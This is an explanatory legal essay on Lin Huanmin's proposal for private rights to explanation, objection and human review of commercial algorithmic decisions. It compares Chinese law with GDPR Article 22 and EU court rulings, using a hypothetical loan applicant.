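# Lin Huanmin's proposal for individual rights against commercial algorithmic decisions

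## Lin's article and the case for private rights

Lin Huanmin (林洹民), a Chinese legal scholar, proposed giving people private rights against companies that use algorithms to make decisions about them. Private rights here are legal claims that a person can bring against the company without waiting for a regulator. The proposal appeared in *Tsinghua Law Review* (清华法学) around 2020, probably in that year's fourth issue and under the title 个人对抗商业自动决策算法的私权设计 (roughly, "Designing private rights for individuals against commercial decision algorithms"). Lin argued for a right to an explanation of the decision, a right to object to it, and a right to human intervention, meaning review by a person with the authority and information to change the outcome.

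China had no general statute on personal data at the time. It passed one, the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), on 20 August 2021, and Article 24 deals with automated decisions. The European Union already had such a rule in Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

For Lin's own views, this account relies on the outline above and on a citation of an earlier Lin article in Li Dan's *算法歧视消费者* (2021), a study of how algorithms discriminate against consumers. The arguments below are those of the scholars named with them, and not necessarily Lin's.

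### Commercial automated decisions

An automated decision is one that a computer program makes about a person by analysing data about them. In *試析「一般資料保護規則」下自動化決策的解釋權爭議*, a paper on the GDPR, Zheng Yiting (2021) adds the condition that no human takes part, and gives job applications and loan eligibility as examples. The decision is commercial when a company makes it in the course of business. Customers may never learn that such a decision was made. For example, Li reports that in 2018 Chinese media accused ride-hailing platforms of charging frequent users more than other people for the same route in the same class of car.

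Wang Menglu (2024) works through the example of credit in *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China*. The designers first choose a target variable, which is what the model will predict. For a lender, this is the customer's creditworthiness. They then collect training data, which may include online purchases and social network activity as well as past loans. Training assigns weights to the inputs that are relevant to the target, and the model adds up the weighted inputs to score each new applicant.

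Nobody at the lender has to write down a rule such as "refuse anyone with two missed payments". Wang Bin (2023), in *自动化行政中算法的法律控制*, an article on government use of algorithms, separates programs that translate an existing legal rule into code from programs that learn for themselves. If a translated rule produces a strange result, someone can read the rule. A learned model may contain only a very large set of weights, fitted to correlations in old data, which even its builders may be unable to restate as reasons. Secrecy adds to the problem. Xu Feng (2019), in *人工智能算法黑箱的法律规制*, uses the term "black box" for algorithms that companies do not disclose, and accepts that disclosure will remain the exception. Publishing a complicated model would end the secrecy but would not make the model easier to understand.

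In a hypothetical example, Chen runs a noodle shop, takes most of her payments in cash and rarely shops online. She applies to an online lender for 50,000 yuan. The lender's model gives her a score of 540, below the cut-off of 600, and she receives a refusal on her phone within seconds. The refusal gives no reasons, and no employee has looked at her application. Two things she doesn't know about lowered her score. The model treats a thin online record as a sign of risk because most borrowers in its training data did much of their buying online. The lender's data also lists a loan she repaid two years ago as unpaid.

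Both faults are realistic. Wang Menglu describes how unrepresentative training data lead to decisions that systematically disadvantage the missing groups, and notes that the Chinese technology company Ant Group developed its systems on data about internet-savvy users. As for errors, regulators fined 21 Chinese banking institutions 87.6 million yuan in the first quarter of 2022 over data governance and reporting. The failures included inaccurate reports to the regulators. These differ from mistakes in customers' files, but they suggest that even closely supervised lenders keep imperfect records.

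### Article 22 of the GDPR

In the EU, Chen's refusal would fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. Its first paragraph gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right doesn't cover decisions in which a person plays a real part, or trivial ones such as the order of songs in a playlist. A refused loan is significant enough, because the recitals, the explanatory statements that precede the GDPR's articles, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

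Paragraph 2 lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the company, EU or national law authorises it and also protects the person's interests, or the person has given explicit consent. These exceptions could cover much of commercial lending. A lender can argue that it could not handle thousands of small applications without a model, though whether that amounts to necessity is debatable. It can also put a consent box on the form.

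Paragraph 3 requires a company that relies on contract or consent to adopt safeguards. At a minimum, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Where a statute authorises the decision instead, the statute must provide the protection. The list does not include a right to an explanation, and Zheng describes the long dispute over whether another part of the GDPR contains one.

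Under paragraph 4, even a decision within the exceptions may not be based on special categories of data, such as health, ethnic origin, religion or political opinion, unless the person explicitly consents or a law serving a substantial public interest allows it. In either case, the company needs suitable safeguards. A lender that used Chen's medical records in its model therefore could not justify this solely by arguing that the loan contract required it.

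Lawyers have disagreed about whether paragraph 1 is a prohibition or a right that a person must invoke. Its wording suggests a right, and it appears in the GDPR's chapter on the rights of the data subject. On that reading, the lender may run its model on everybody and has to stop only for those who object. If the paragraph is a prohibition, the lender breaks the law by sending the refusal unless an exception applies, even if Chen has never heard of Article 22. The structure of the article favours a prohibition. A list of permitted cases makes most sense as exceptions to a ban, and there would be little reason to include explicit consent among them if silence were already enough.

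The EU's data protection authorities adopted this second reading in their joint guidelines, and Wang Yuan (2022), in *完全自动化决策拒绝权之正当性及其实现路径*, also describes EU law as a general ban with exceptions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU effectively settled the question in the EU when it held, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that the prohibition applies without a person having to invoke it individually.

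The dispute matters for Lin's proposal because a private right, unlike a prohibition, protects only people who exercise it. Article 22 combines a ban in paragraph 1 with claims in paragraph 3 that help Chen only if she uses them. Wang Yuan would put more weight on the company's obligations, and interprets human involvement as a duty of whoever processes the data rather than a right of the person concerned. Wang argues that a duty serves justice in the individual case and makes it clear who is responsible. Lin's proposal instead makes human intervention a right of the person affected.

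### Chinese law in 2020

A Chinese borrower in Chen's position had much less law to rely on in 2020. Article 18 of the E-Commerce Law, in force since January 2019, required businesses that tailored search results to a consumer's interests or habits to also offer that consumer options that did not target personal characteristics. This did not help a borrower who had been refused credit.

The Civil Code, which China passed in May 2020 and brought into force in January 2021, was broader. Its book on personality rights has a chapter on privacy and personal information. Wang Qinghua (2022), in *个人信息权的体系化解释*, sees in this chapter the influence of scholars who wanted private law to protect personal information. Under the chapter, companies generally need consent to process personal information, and people can inspect their data and have errors corrected. Chen could have used it to challenge the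 entry for the repaid loan if she had known the entry existed. But the Code has no rule on automated decisions. It also does not use the phrase "right to personal information", as Zhu Zhen (2022) points out in *捍卫权利模式*, and provides only that the law protects personal information.

The closest rule to Lin's proposal was a clause in the Personal Information Security Specification, a national standard whose 2020 edition took effect that October. It called on companies to provide a complaints channel and support human review when an automated decision, such as one setting a credit or loan limit, could significantly affect a person. However, the standard was only a recommendation, so Chen could not sue under it.

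Li describes a lawsuit from the period that illustrates how little evidence a customer had. Liu Quan sued the operator of the food delivery platform Meituan for price discrimination, citing two orders for the same goods from the same shop to the same address. The appeal court noted that the times of the orders differed, accepted that the company adjusted its delivery fees to the volume of trade, and found no wrong. That explanation may well have been true, but Liu had to build a case by comparing prices, while the company had the records of how it had set them.

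### Why individuals, and why companies

Lin's earlier article, published in 2019 in the journal 法律科学, approached the problem through regulation. Its title describes a "dual" regulatory path with "data activity advisers" (数据活动顾问) at its core. Li, who cites the article, proposes a version of this idea in which internet companies above a certain size would have to employ an "algorithm adviser" with technical and legal training, modeled on the data protection officers that German law requires. The adviser would disclose where the company's data came from and explain how its algorithms reached particular results. To protect trade secrets, Li would allow companies to limit these explanations to the enforcement authorities.

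Under that arrangement Chen would learn nothing. The authorities might discover that the model penalises people with thin online records, because that pattern shows up across thousands of applications, but they are much less likely to discover that one shopkeeper repaid a loan. Wang Menglu makes a related point about credit models, which assess people mainly on attributes they share with others in the same risk category and not on their own merit. Often only the person concerned knows where the category doesn't fit, and this seems the best practical reason for giving that person a claim. There is also reason to keep the regulator, because Chen cannot see patterns across other people's applications.

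*商业算法自动化决策的私权构建与实现*, a later article on the same subject as Lin's, argues that individual rights serve mainly to protect people's position as subjects when technology threatens it. On this view, Chen would have a grievance even if her score were correct, because a company decided something important to her without giving her any way to respond.

Lin's proposal covers only companies, whereas Article 22 also applies to public bodies. The narrower scope has a sensible legal ground, though it may not have been Lin's. A public authority needs a basis in law for what it does. Wang Bin's worries about government algorithms follow from this requirement: designers may alter the law when they translate it into code, and a program's decisions may go beyond what the law authorises. A private lender needs no statute to turn a customer down, so Chen cannot complain that it exceeded its powers, and she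 would need a new right to have a claim against it. If she asks how it reached its decision, the lender may plead trade secrecy.

### Can people use such rights?

Rights of this kind depend on people noticing a problem, understanding it and acting. Xie Zhengshan (2020), in *数据驱动时代的数据隐私保护*, doubts that they can. The article is about data privacy in general, with self-driving cars as its main example. Xie criticizes the principle of individual control, under which people protect themselves by deciding who may use their data, and calls this control largely an illusion. People skip privacy policies because they take time to read and the language is obscure. Even a careful reader could not weigh the risks of consenting, because harm often arises only when several companies combine their data, and the policies are vague about who the other companies are. If no comparable service exists, people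 have little real choice to refuse. A self-driving car must exchange data continuously, and interrupting this exchange to ask for consent could cause an accident.

The objection to Lin's rights is weaker than it first appears, at least for loans, because most of Xie's evidence concerns consent, which people give in advance to uses they cannot foresee. Chen would use her rights after the decision, against one company, over one result that she already knows and cares about, so she has a motive to read what the lender sends her. The objection is much stronger where the decision is invisible, as with a personalised price, because a customer who suspects nothing will not ask for an explanation. It also partly applies to Chen, since she still has to understand the answer and find the time to pursue it.

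Xie proposes treating companies that hold personal data as fiduciaries, which the law requires to act in the interest of those who depend on them, as an asset manager must for a client. These companies would owe duties of care, protection and loyalty. A company would breach its duty of loyalty if it refused someone a job or insurance because the data predicted a serious illness. People could sue over the breach itself, so they would largely avoid the problem of proving their loss. Courts could develop these duties from the principle of good faith in Chinese civil law, and could hold companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to a higher standard because users rely on them more.

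This would relieve Chen of some of the work, but loyalty is an awkward duty to impose on a lender. Their interests conflict on the question in dispute, whether she is a good risk, and a duty of loyalty can hardly require the lender to make loans it expects to lose money on. Xie accepts that data companies would owe narrower duties than traditional fiduciaries. Xie also wants these duties to supplement individual control, and endorses the view that imperfect autonomy is better than none.

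Zhu offers a fuller defence of rights, though against a different opponent, the legal scholar Gao Fuping. Gao argued in 2018 that personal information is a public resource, that individual control of it is out of date, and that the law should instead regulate how companies use it. Zhu replies that this confuses having a right with having exclusive control, since a right can give way to other interests and still be a right. Zhu also argues that society benefits from protecting each member's privacy as well as from the free flow of information and the data economy, so there is a public interest on both sides.

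Zhu argues that rights give people the ability to make claims. The argument comes from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, who imagined a world much like ours except that nobody has rights. People there may be treated well, but they cannot demand good treatment as their due, and Feinberg held that self-respect depends on being able to do so. Zhu concedes in a footnote that this may not hold everywhere, since a Confucian society with fair and reliable institutions might sustain self-respect without rights. The more legal argument is that rights can generate new duties. Legislators can list only the company obligations they think of, but a judge can derive others from a general right, which is an advantage when technology changes faster than legislation. People who have only a legally protected interest, rather than a right, must wait for the authorities to enforce it.

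This only partly answers Xie, because it gives a good reason for Chen to have a claim but no reason to expect her to win. Zhu more or less concedes this, allowing that private lawsuits may be an inefficient way to protect personal information and that legislation should consist mainly of duties and prohibitions, with rights as a backup. Experience with price discrimination supports the concession. Wen Shiyang and Zhu Haoyu (2025), in *从消费者权到个人信息保护*, report that consumers still very rarely win such cases, even though the PIPL now addresses the practice directly.

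## The right to explanation

Lin's proposed right to explanation would let people require a company to explain how or why it reached an automated decision. This definition leaves most of the design open. Ben Zhaoqing (2024), in *算法解释权*, sorts the open questions into who may claim an explanation, when they may claim it, and what it must contain. Courts and other scholars have proposed answers.

The person whom the decision concerns is the obvious claimant, but it is harder to settle when the company should explain. When Chen applies for her loan, the lender can only describe its system in general, because there is no result to explain yet. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, argue that companies owe an explanation afterwards. Because nobody can foresee every use that a learning system will make of personal data, they regard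 consent as an act of trust that leaves the transaction unfinished, so the company still has to account for what it did. Lü Bingbin, in *論個人信息處理者的算法說明義務*, also starts from informed consent but proposes a more modest duty, under which companies would give useful information about the algorithm and its use, without technical details or complex mathematics.

### What the lender could tell Chen

Chen scored 540 against a cut-off of 600. The lender could give her the same general description of its system as every other applicant: the model scores applicants on their income, past loans and online purchases, and the lender approves anyone who reaches 600. Xu wants this description to cover the algorithm's assumptions, limits, logic, type, function, designer, risks and any major changes. The limits might be the most useful part for Chen, if the lender admitted that its training data included few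 people who trade in cash.

The lender could instead tell Chen which factors decided her case. Suppose a typical applicant scores 640. Compared with that applicant, Chen loses 70 points for her thin online record and 45 for the loan listed as unpaid, and gains 15 for her income of 9,000 yuan a month. Her score is therefore 640 − 70 − 45 + 15 = 540. Chen would see at once that the entry for the unpaid loan is false.

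A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result. To find one, the lender changes an input, runs the model again and checks whether the refusal becomes an approval. If each extra 1,000 yuan of monthly income adds 5 points, Chen needed another 12,000 yuan a month, for a total of 21,000, to make up the missing 60 points. An ordinary online record would also have been enough, raising her score to 610, but correcting the loan entry alone would have raised it only to 585.

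A lender that has to give only one counterfactual can choose which one to give. If it picks income, Chen learns that she would have needed to earn more than twice as much, but she does not learn about the false entry. The list of factors is better for finding mistakes, but a well-chosen counterfactual is more useful for planning the next application.

An Jincheng (2023), in *算法透明层次论*, distinguishes model-centred explanations, which cover the system as a whole, from user-centred ones, which cover what matters to one person. An would normally require a company to tell people why they got their result, what they should change to get a different one, what people like them are like in broad terms, and whether their case is too unusual for the system to judge accurately. On the last point, an honest lender would have to tell Chen that its model is unreliable for cash businesses.

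In *AI 可解釋性的法學意義及其實踐*, Huang Sieh-Chuen (黃詩淳) makes the same distinction but is more willing to include information about the model. Huang's model-centred explanation contains a summary of the training data, the type of model, its most important factors and how well it performs, but not the source code or the weight of each factor. On this view, Chen could learn that her online record mattered a great deal, but not that it lowered her score by 70 points.

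### The dispute over the GDPR's wording

The GDPR mentions an explanation of an individual decision only in recital 71, which includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" among its safeguards for automated decisions. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create an obligation by itself. Article 22, which binds companies, repeats the recital's other safeguards but omits this one. The European Parliament had proposed putting a right to an explanation in the article, but the negotiators left it in the recital, which suggests that they omitted it from the article deliberately.

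Supporters of the right therefore relied on Article 15(1)(h). Article 15 lets people ask a company what it does with their data, and point (h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that this covers only how the system works in general. The same phrase appears in Articles 13 and 14, which apply when a company collects data or soon after, usually before there is any decision to explain. Critics of this reading replied that information is meaningful only if people can use it, for instance to contest a decision, and that a general description rarely lets them do so.

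Both readings are reasonable, and scholars argued over them for years. Zhang Xin concluded in *演算法解釋權與演算法治理路徑研究* that the GDPR contained a limited and weakened right to explanation, which other rights and the required impact assessments partly reinforced. Zheng noted in 2021 that a 2020 European Parliament document seemed to favour the right, but still doubted that anyone could derive it from the GDPR's individual articles.

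### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice of the EU settled the main point on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked the credit company about the logic involved and received very little information. The Vienna court that referred the case said the information disclosed suggested that CK's credit was good, which did little to explain the refusal.

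The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The company must describe, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the particular result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation meets this standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

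In the EU, then, Chen's lender would have to explain how its method applied to her data, not just send her the general description it gives everybody. The lender could try giving her a single counterfactual, but it is less clear whether that would satisfy the Court. An answer about income alone seems a poor fit with the judgment, because it would conceal the false entry and tell her little about how the lender used her data. The ruling binds courts in the EU and has no force in China.

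### Trade secrets

Credit companies have a reason to resist disclosure, since a competitor that knew a lender's factors and weights could copy the model without paying for the research behind it. Shen Weiwei (2019), in *算法透明原则的迷思*, a critique of the principle that algorithms should be transparent, describes how financial institutions invoke patents, copyright, trade secrets and even trade marks against disclosure. They also cite the privacy of their customers, whose data may be part of what an outsider wants to see.

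Austrian law generally excluded access to personal data if access would endanger a business secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice rejected such a general exclusion because the interests in access and secrecy have to be weighed case by case. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or protected data about other people, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

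This arrangement is better for Chen than Li's proposal, which would let companies explain their decisions only to the authorities. Here the authority examines the secret to decide what to tell her. It may well withhold the exact weights, but she doesn't need them to discover that the lender counted a repaid loan as unpaid, and it is hard to see how that fact about her own file could be the lender's trade secret. The drawback is that a company can delay an explanation by claiming secrecy and waiting for a ruling.

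### Gaming

Shen's best-known example of gaming is Google. The company published the principles of PageRank, its early method for ranking search results, and low-quality websites used them to raise their rankings. Google then disclosed less and less, and Shen argues that the secrecy now protects people who want good results. The same problem has higher stakes in airport security, where a terrorist who knew how the algorithm selects passengers for extra checks could plan to avoid selection.

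Whether this is a problem for lenders depends on the factor. If Chen raises her income, her score goes up because she has become a better risk, but if she starts buying noodles online to build up her purchase record, her score goes up without any change in her ability to repay. Once many applicants do this, the online record no longer helps lenders predict repayment.

An explanation given to one applicant after the decision reveals much less than a published algorithm does. Applicants could still learn how to get around the algorithm by comparing answers, and fraudsters by applying repeatedly under different names, so it would be reasonable to let a lender withhold details of its fraud checks. But a general refusal to explain would go much further than this risk justifies, because it would also hide factors that applicants cannot easily fake, such as a record of repaid loans.

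### Models too complex to explain

Shen gives several reasons why a published algorithm may still be impossible to understand. Even simple programs can have properties that no general method can determine, and in large systems the parts interact in ways that engineers cannot predict. Learned models are even harder to understand because some keep changing, so a disclosed version may already be out of date. Shen points to AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go. Its engineers were amateurs at the game and could not have explained each move, which Shen suggests might have required the skill of a world champion.

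An thinks that this pessimism belongs to an earlier stage of the technology. Many commercial models are simple enough to follow from the start. An calls a model observable if people can easily follow its logic, decomposable if they can explain each of its parts, and simulatable if they could work through the calculation themselves. A small decision tree, which sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions, can meet all three tests. Combining many trees usually improves the predictions, but nobody can do the resulting calculation by hand.

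For such models, An relies on methods that explain decisions after the fact. One fits a simple model to the complicated one in the region relevant to the decision. Another, based on Shapley values from game theory, scores each factor by how the result changes when that factor is added to the calculation.

Chen's case can show what the second method does. Suppose now that her two penalties interact. The unpaid loan costs 30 points for someone with an ordinary online record but 60 for someone with a thin one. The thin record costs 55 points without the unpaid loan and 85 with it. Together they cost 115 points in either order, as 30 + 85 or as 55 + 60. The method averages over the two orders:

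- unpaid loan: (30 + 60) / 2 = 45 points
- thin online record: (55 + 85) / 2 = 70 points

These are the same figures as in the simple model, and her score is still 540. But because her record is thin, correcting the loan entry would now restore 60 points, just enough to bring her to 600. Going by the list of factors, the correction would only bring her to 585. So although the list summarizes the decision fairly, it is a bad guide to what would have changed it.

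So An is right that companies can explain complicated models, but the explanation may mislead even when the arithmetic is correct. A counterfactual avoids this fault because the lender finds it by running the real model again. The lender also has to keep the version it used, which deals reasonably well with Shen's point about changing models.

### Explanations that help nobody

Most people, judges included, cannot read source code, and a company can make things worse by disclosing too much. Shen compares this to firms that bury investigators in tens of thousands of irrelevant documents. Experts also miss problems, as they did with Heartbleed, a serious security flaw that went unnoticed in openly published code for two years.

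People may also doubt that the company followed the rule it disclosed. Shen cites Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant whom the program COMPAS rated as likely to reoffend. Shen argues that no matter how open the program was, Loomis could still have doubted that the disclosed rules produced his rating. The Court of Justice's words "actually applied" make an invented explanation unlawful, but Chen has no way to detect one, so someone with access to the lender's records would have to check.

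Shen would rely mainly on holding companies responsible for results, with transparency as a supporting tool. This conflicts with Lin's proposal less than it seems to, because by transparency Shen means advance disclosure of things such as source code and data. Shen explicitly counts explanation among the tools for use after a decision, alongside audits, testing and remedies. A person who wants to hold a lender responsible usually needs to know first what went wrong.

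In reply to Shen, An argues that transparency matters directly to the people affected, because a borrower who gets no reasons cannot learn how the bank assesses her or adapt. Other tools could replace disclosure if it only supplied evidence or helped engineers improve a model, but they cannot meet this need. An compares this with the film *The Story of Qiu Ju* (秋菊打官司), whose heroine persists in demanding an explanation for a wrong. Openness can also restrain companies through their reputation. After the press reported that Meituan's algorithm for setting delivery times put couriers under dangerous pressure, the company disclosed and improved it, although An thinks legal liability would have been hard to establish. The case is good evidence for publicity but weaker evidence for an individual right, because journalists exposed the problem.

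An then sets the strictness of each rule by its purpose and by what the technology allows:

| Rule | Strictness |
|---|---|
| Publishing source code, or choosing models that are easy to understand | The company may decline but must say why |
| Explaining a decision | Fixed procedure, flexible content |
| Telling people that an algorithm is in use | Strict duty with heavy liability |

The strict duty of notice helps customers who would not otherwise think to ask, such as those who pay a personalised price. *商业算法自动化决策的私权构建与实现* similarly separates the right to know about an algorithm from the right to an explanation. An would treat a company's failure to give notice as a defective product warning, so that a harmed customer would not have to prove fault.

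An borrows the procedure for explanations from Chinese company law, which used it for shareholders who wanted to inspect the accounts. The company had 15 days to answer and had to justify a refusal. Chen would state in writing what she wanted to know. The lender would have to tell her who controls the algorithm and how it affects her, and would normally have to answer An's four personal questions. It could refuse to explain the whole model on grounds such as technical cost, and she could take a dispute to court.

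This answers much of Shen's critique, because companies would make the expensive and easily abused kinds of disclosure only voluntarily. Its weakness is that the lender decides first what it can explain, even though it knows far more about the model than Chen does and may have something to hide. If the lender refuses unreasonably, she has to sue over the explanation before she can argue about the loan.

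## The rights to object and to human intervention

An explanation may show Chen that the lender got her case wrong, but it doesn't oblige the lender to act. Lin's right to object would let Chen contest or reject the decision, and the right to human intervention would have a person review it. The procedure and exceptions described below come from the GDPR and other scholars, and Lin may have designed them differently.

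These rights depend on each other. If Chen can object but cannot reach a person, the lender can run her application through the same model again and send her the same refusal. If an employee reviews her file without hearing from her, the employee sees the same false entry that the model used and has no reason to doubt it. And without an explanation, Chen doesn't know what to object to. *Necessity and Institutional Design of Introducing a Qualified Right to Human Review* (Yu, 2026) similarly combines a clear right to an explanation with "substantive and meaningful" human intervention in its proposal for Hong Kong.

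### Contesting a result and refusing the machine

*The right to human decision*, a paper on the law and ethics of such rights, distinguishes contesting an AI decision before a human reviewer from opting out of AI decisions. If Chen contests the refusal, she accepts that a model may assess her but argues that it got this result wrong. If she opts out, she can ask for a loan officer to decide without having to show any error. The lender has met its obligation once the officer decides, even if the officer also refuses the loan. Lin's right seems to include both claims, since it covers contesting and rejecting decisions.

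The paper also discusses excluding machines entirely from certain kinds of decision, which normally requires a legislature to act. Huq (2020) recounts in *A Right to a Human Decision* that a 1978 French law barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated personality profile. In 2003, Italy prohibited purely automated decisions in judicial proceedings but gave people only a right to object to those made by private companies. The Italian rule for companies resembles Lin's later proposal.

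The GDPR's "right to object" is a different right. Under Article 21, Chen could tell the lender to stop using her shopping records, and it would have to stop unless it showed compelling grounds that overrode her interests. But apart from direct marketing, the right mainly covers processing that a company justifies by its own legitimate interests, so Chen couldn't use it if the lender relied on her consent or on the loan contract. Even if her objection succeeded, the lender could still refuse her based on the model's assessment of the remaining data.

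### The objection step by step

The decision must first affect Chen significantly. Refusing her a loan of 50,000 yuan meets the test in Article 22, but offering her worse terms is harder to classify. If the lender charged her 14% interest instead of 11%, a one-year loan repaid at the end would cost her an extra 1,500 yuan, about a sixth of her monthly income. She and the lender could reasonably disagree about whether that is significant. Raising a taxi fare by three yuan would almost certainly fail the test, even if the company raised it for a million passengers.

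Chen then objects in writing. She attaches the receipt for the loan she repaid, and a year of the noodle shop's accounts to show a steady income that leaves little trace online. Under the GDPR, the lender would normally have a month to respond, with up to two more months for complex requests, and usually could not charge her. Article 18 would also let her demand that the lender restrict its use of the disputed entry while it checked the entry's accuracy.

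The lender must now give the case to someone who can change the result. That person needs Chen's evidence as well as her data and the factors behind her score. Correcting the entry and rerunning the model would not be enough, because in the simple version of the model the correction raises her score only from 540 to 585, and she would be refused again. The reviewer has to consider whether a thin online record is a sign of risk in someone who runs a cash business, which the model cannot do.

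The reviewer might approve the loan, offer a smaller one or uphold the refusal. Upholding it could be correct, for example if the accounts show that the shop's takings have halved, but the reviewer should then answer the points Chen raised instead of repeating the score. She has a right to a proper review but not to a loan. If the reviewer ignored her receipt, she could complain to the data protection authority or go to court, but a court would be much more likely to order a new review than to order the loan.

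A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception in Article 22 still owes her this review.

### Adding a person in name only

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and a company can try to avoid it by adding a human step. Suppose Chen's lender hires a clerk who sees each applicant's name and score and clicks "refuse" for anyone below 600. At 30 seconds a file, the clerk gets through 960 applications in an eight-hour day. If the click counts as human involvement, Chen loses her rights under Article 22 even though her treatment hasn't changed.

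The EU authorities' guidelines are meant to prevent this. Huq reports that, under the guidelines, a decision falls outside Article 22 only if the human review is meaningful, which includes considering other factors before making the final decision. But the GDPR itself contains no test for the quality of the review, and an applicant cannot see what the clerk did.

Courts can demand evidence from the company. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered cases in which Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had taken part in the decisions, but the court was not persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic.

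Human involvement can become nominal even if nobody is trying to avoid the law. Shi Lidong (2022), in *自动化行政中的人工干预机制*, examined automated administration in Chinese policing and concluded that automated equipment had come to dominate the officials as well as the people they deal with.

### The SCHUFA judgment

A lender can also buy the score from another company. In the German case that led to the SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21), a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information from the credit bureau SCHUFA. She asked the bureau what had gone into her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

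On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU rejected this division of the process. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

The Court was concerned that treating only the lender as the decision-maker would leave a gap in protection. The person would be unable to use the GDPR's rules on automated decisions to get an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender would not be able to give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court's ruling was a considerable change, because the one German ruling that Huq mentions had put credit scoring outside the equivalent rule in the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR.

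The judgment makes it much less useful for a lender to have a clerk nominally make the decision. If the clerk nearly always follows a credit bureau's score, the score itself counts as the decision. The same reasoning should apply when a lender calculates its own score, as Chen's lender does, although the Court did not have to decide that.

A reviewer at the credit bureau can correct a score but cannot grant the loan, so the applicant still needs the lender to reconsider. It is also unclear how much reliance on a score counts as strong. A bank whose loan officers depart from the score in a fifth of cases might or might not qualify, and *The right to human decision* predicts that hybrid human-AI decision makers will make the distinction even less clear.

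### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the opening of Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new text would drop the phrase about a right not to be subject to automated decisions and list the three existing exceptions as cases in which companies may make them. One of these cases is when the decision is necessary for a contract, and an automated decision could meet that test even if a person could have made it.

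The proposed amendment to Article 22 would remove the best argument against a lender that relies on the contract exception, which is that loan officers managed without models for a long time. Chen could still demand human intervention and contest the decision, because the amendment leaves those safeguards in place. Article 22 would therefore move closer to Lin's model, in which protection depends on people using their rights. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU must both agree to the amendment, and either can seek changes.

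### Do human reviewers correct errors?

The evidence on oversight by people who routinely work with an algorithm's recommendations is discouraging. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues studied such oversight for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). They had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending choices with recommendations from an AI system. Some participants used a system designed to be fair, and others used one that discriminated. Both groups were equally likely to follow the recommendations, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

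One possible explanation is that people trust computers too much. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), which reports three Dutch experiments with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. They compared how closely people followed the same kind of advice from an algorithm and from a human expert, and found that people did not defer more to the algorithm. In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, but the civil servants did not show this pattern. So distrust of computers alone would probably not make someone a good reviewer.

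Neither study tested the situation Lin's rights would create, in which a person has complained and supplied new evidence. American health insurance offers a rough comparison. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that in 2023 private insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme wholly or partly denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of those they reconsidered. Many of these denials did not come from algorithms, and appeals may succeed because they supply paperwork missing from the original request. Still, the figures suggest that most people don't object, but that review can change many results when someone does.

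A reviewer therefore needs more than formal power to overturn the model. An employee who must justify every approval to a manager, but never a refusal, has little real authority. The reviewer also needs enough time to read the file and should see the applicant's evidence. Assessing the case before seeing the score would help, though it takes longer. Regulators could check how often reviewers change decisions. A rate near zero would be a reason to investigate, but not proof that the review is a sham, because the model might be good or the objections weak.

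### A duty on every decision or a right on request

Treating human involvement as the company's duty, as Wang Yuan does, helps people who would never object, but it would be expensive if the duty covered every decision. A lender that refuses 100,000 applications a month and spends 20 minutes reviewing each refusal would need about 200 full-time reviewers. If it reviewed only the refusals that applicants objected to, and 3% objected, it would need six. A lender required to review every refusal would be tempted to hire only six people and give each file about half a minute.

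The best reply to Wang is that a right to human intervention on request lets reviewers spend their time on cases where the applicant has something to add. It also imposes a duty on the company once the person asks. Wang's account of Chinese law comes close to this position. Wang argues that under Chinese law a person can bring about human involvement indirectly by refusing an automated decision, and that this avoids burdening companies so heavily that it holds back the AI industry. Wang also sees refusal as a way to take part before, during and after the decision, not only as a remedy afterwards. On that view, Chen could ask for a loan officer when she applies.

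A right that applies only on request does nothing for applicants who don't ask. A sensible rule would also require the company to check a random sample of refusals, which could reveal errors that nobody had noticed.

### An illusory promise?

Tang Linyao (唐林垚) published a 2020 article in the journal 东方法学 whose title translates roughly as "The illusory promise of a 'right to escape automated algorithmic decisions'". *论自动化行政的正当性基础*, an article on automated government that cites Tang's, raises a doubt about consent similar to Xie's: people who agree to an automated decision without understanding it are not really deciding for themselves.

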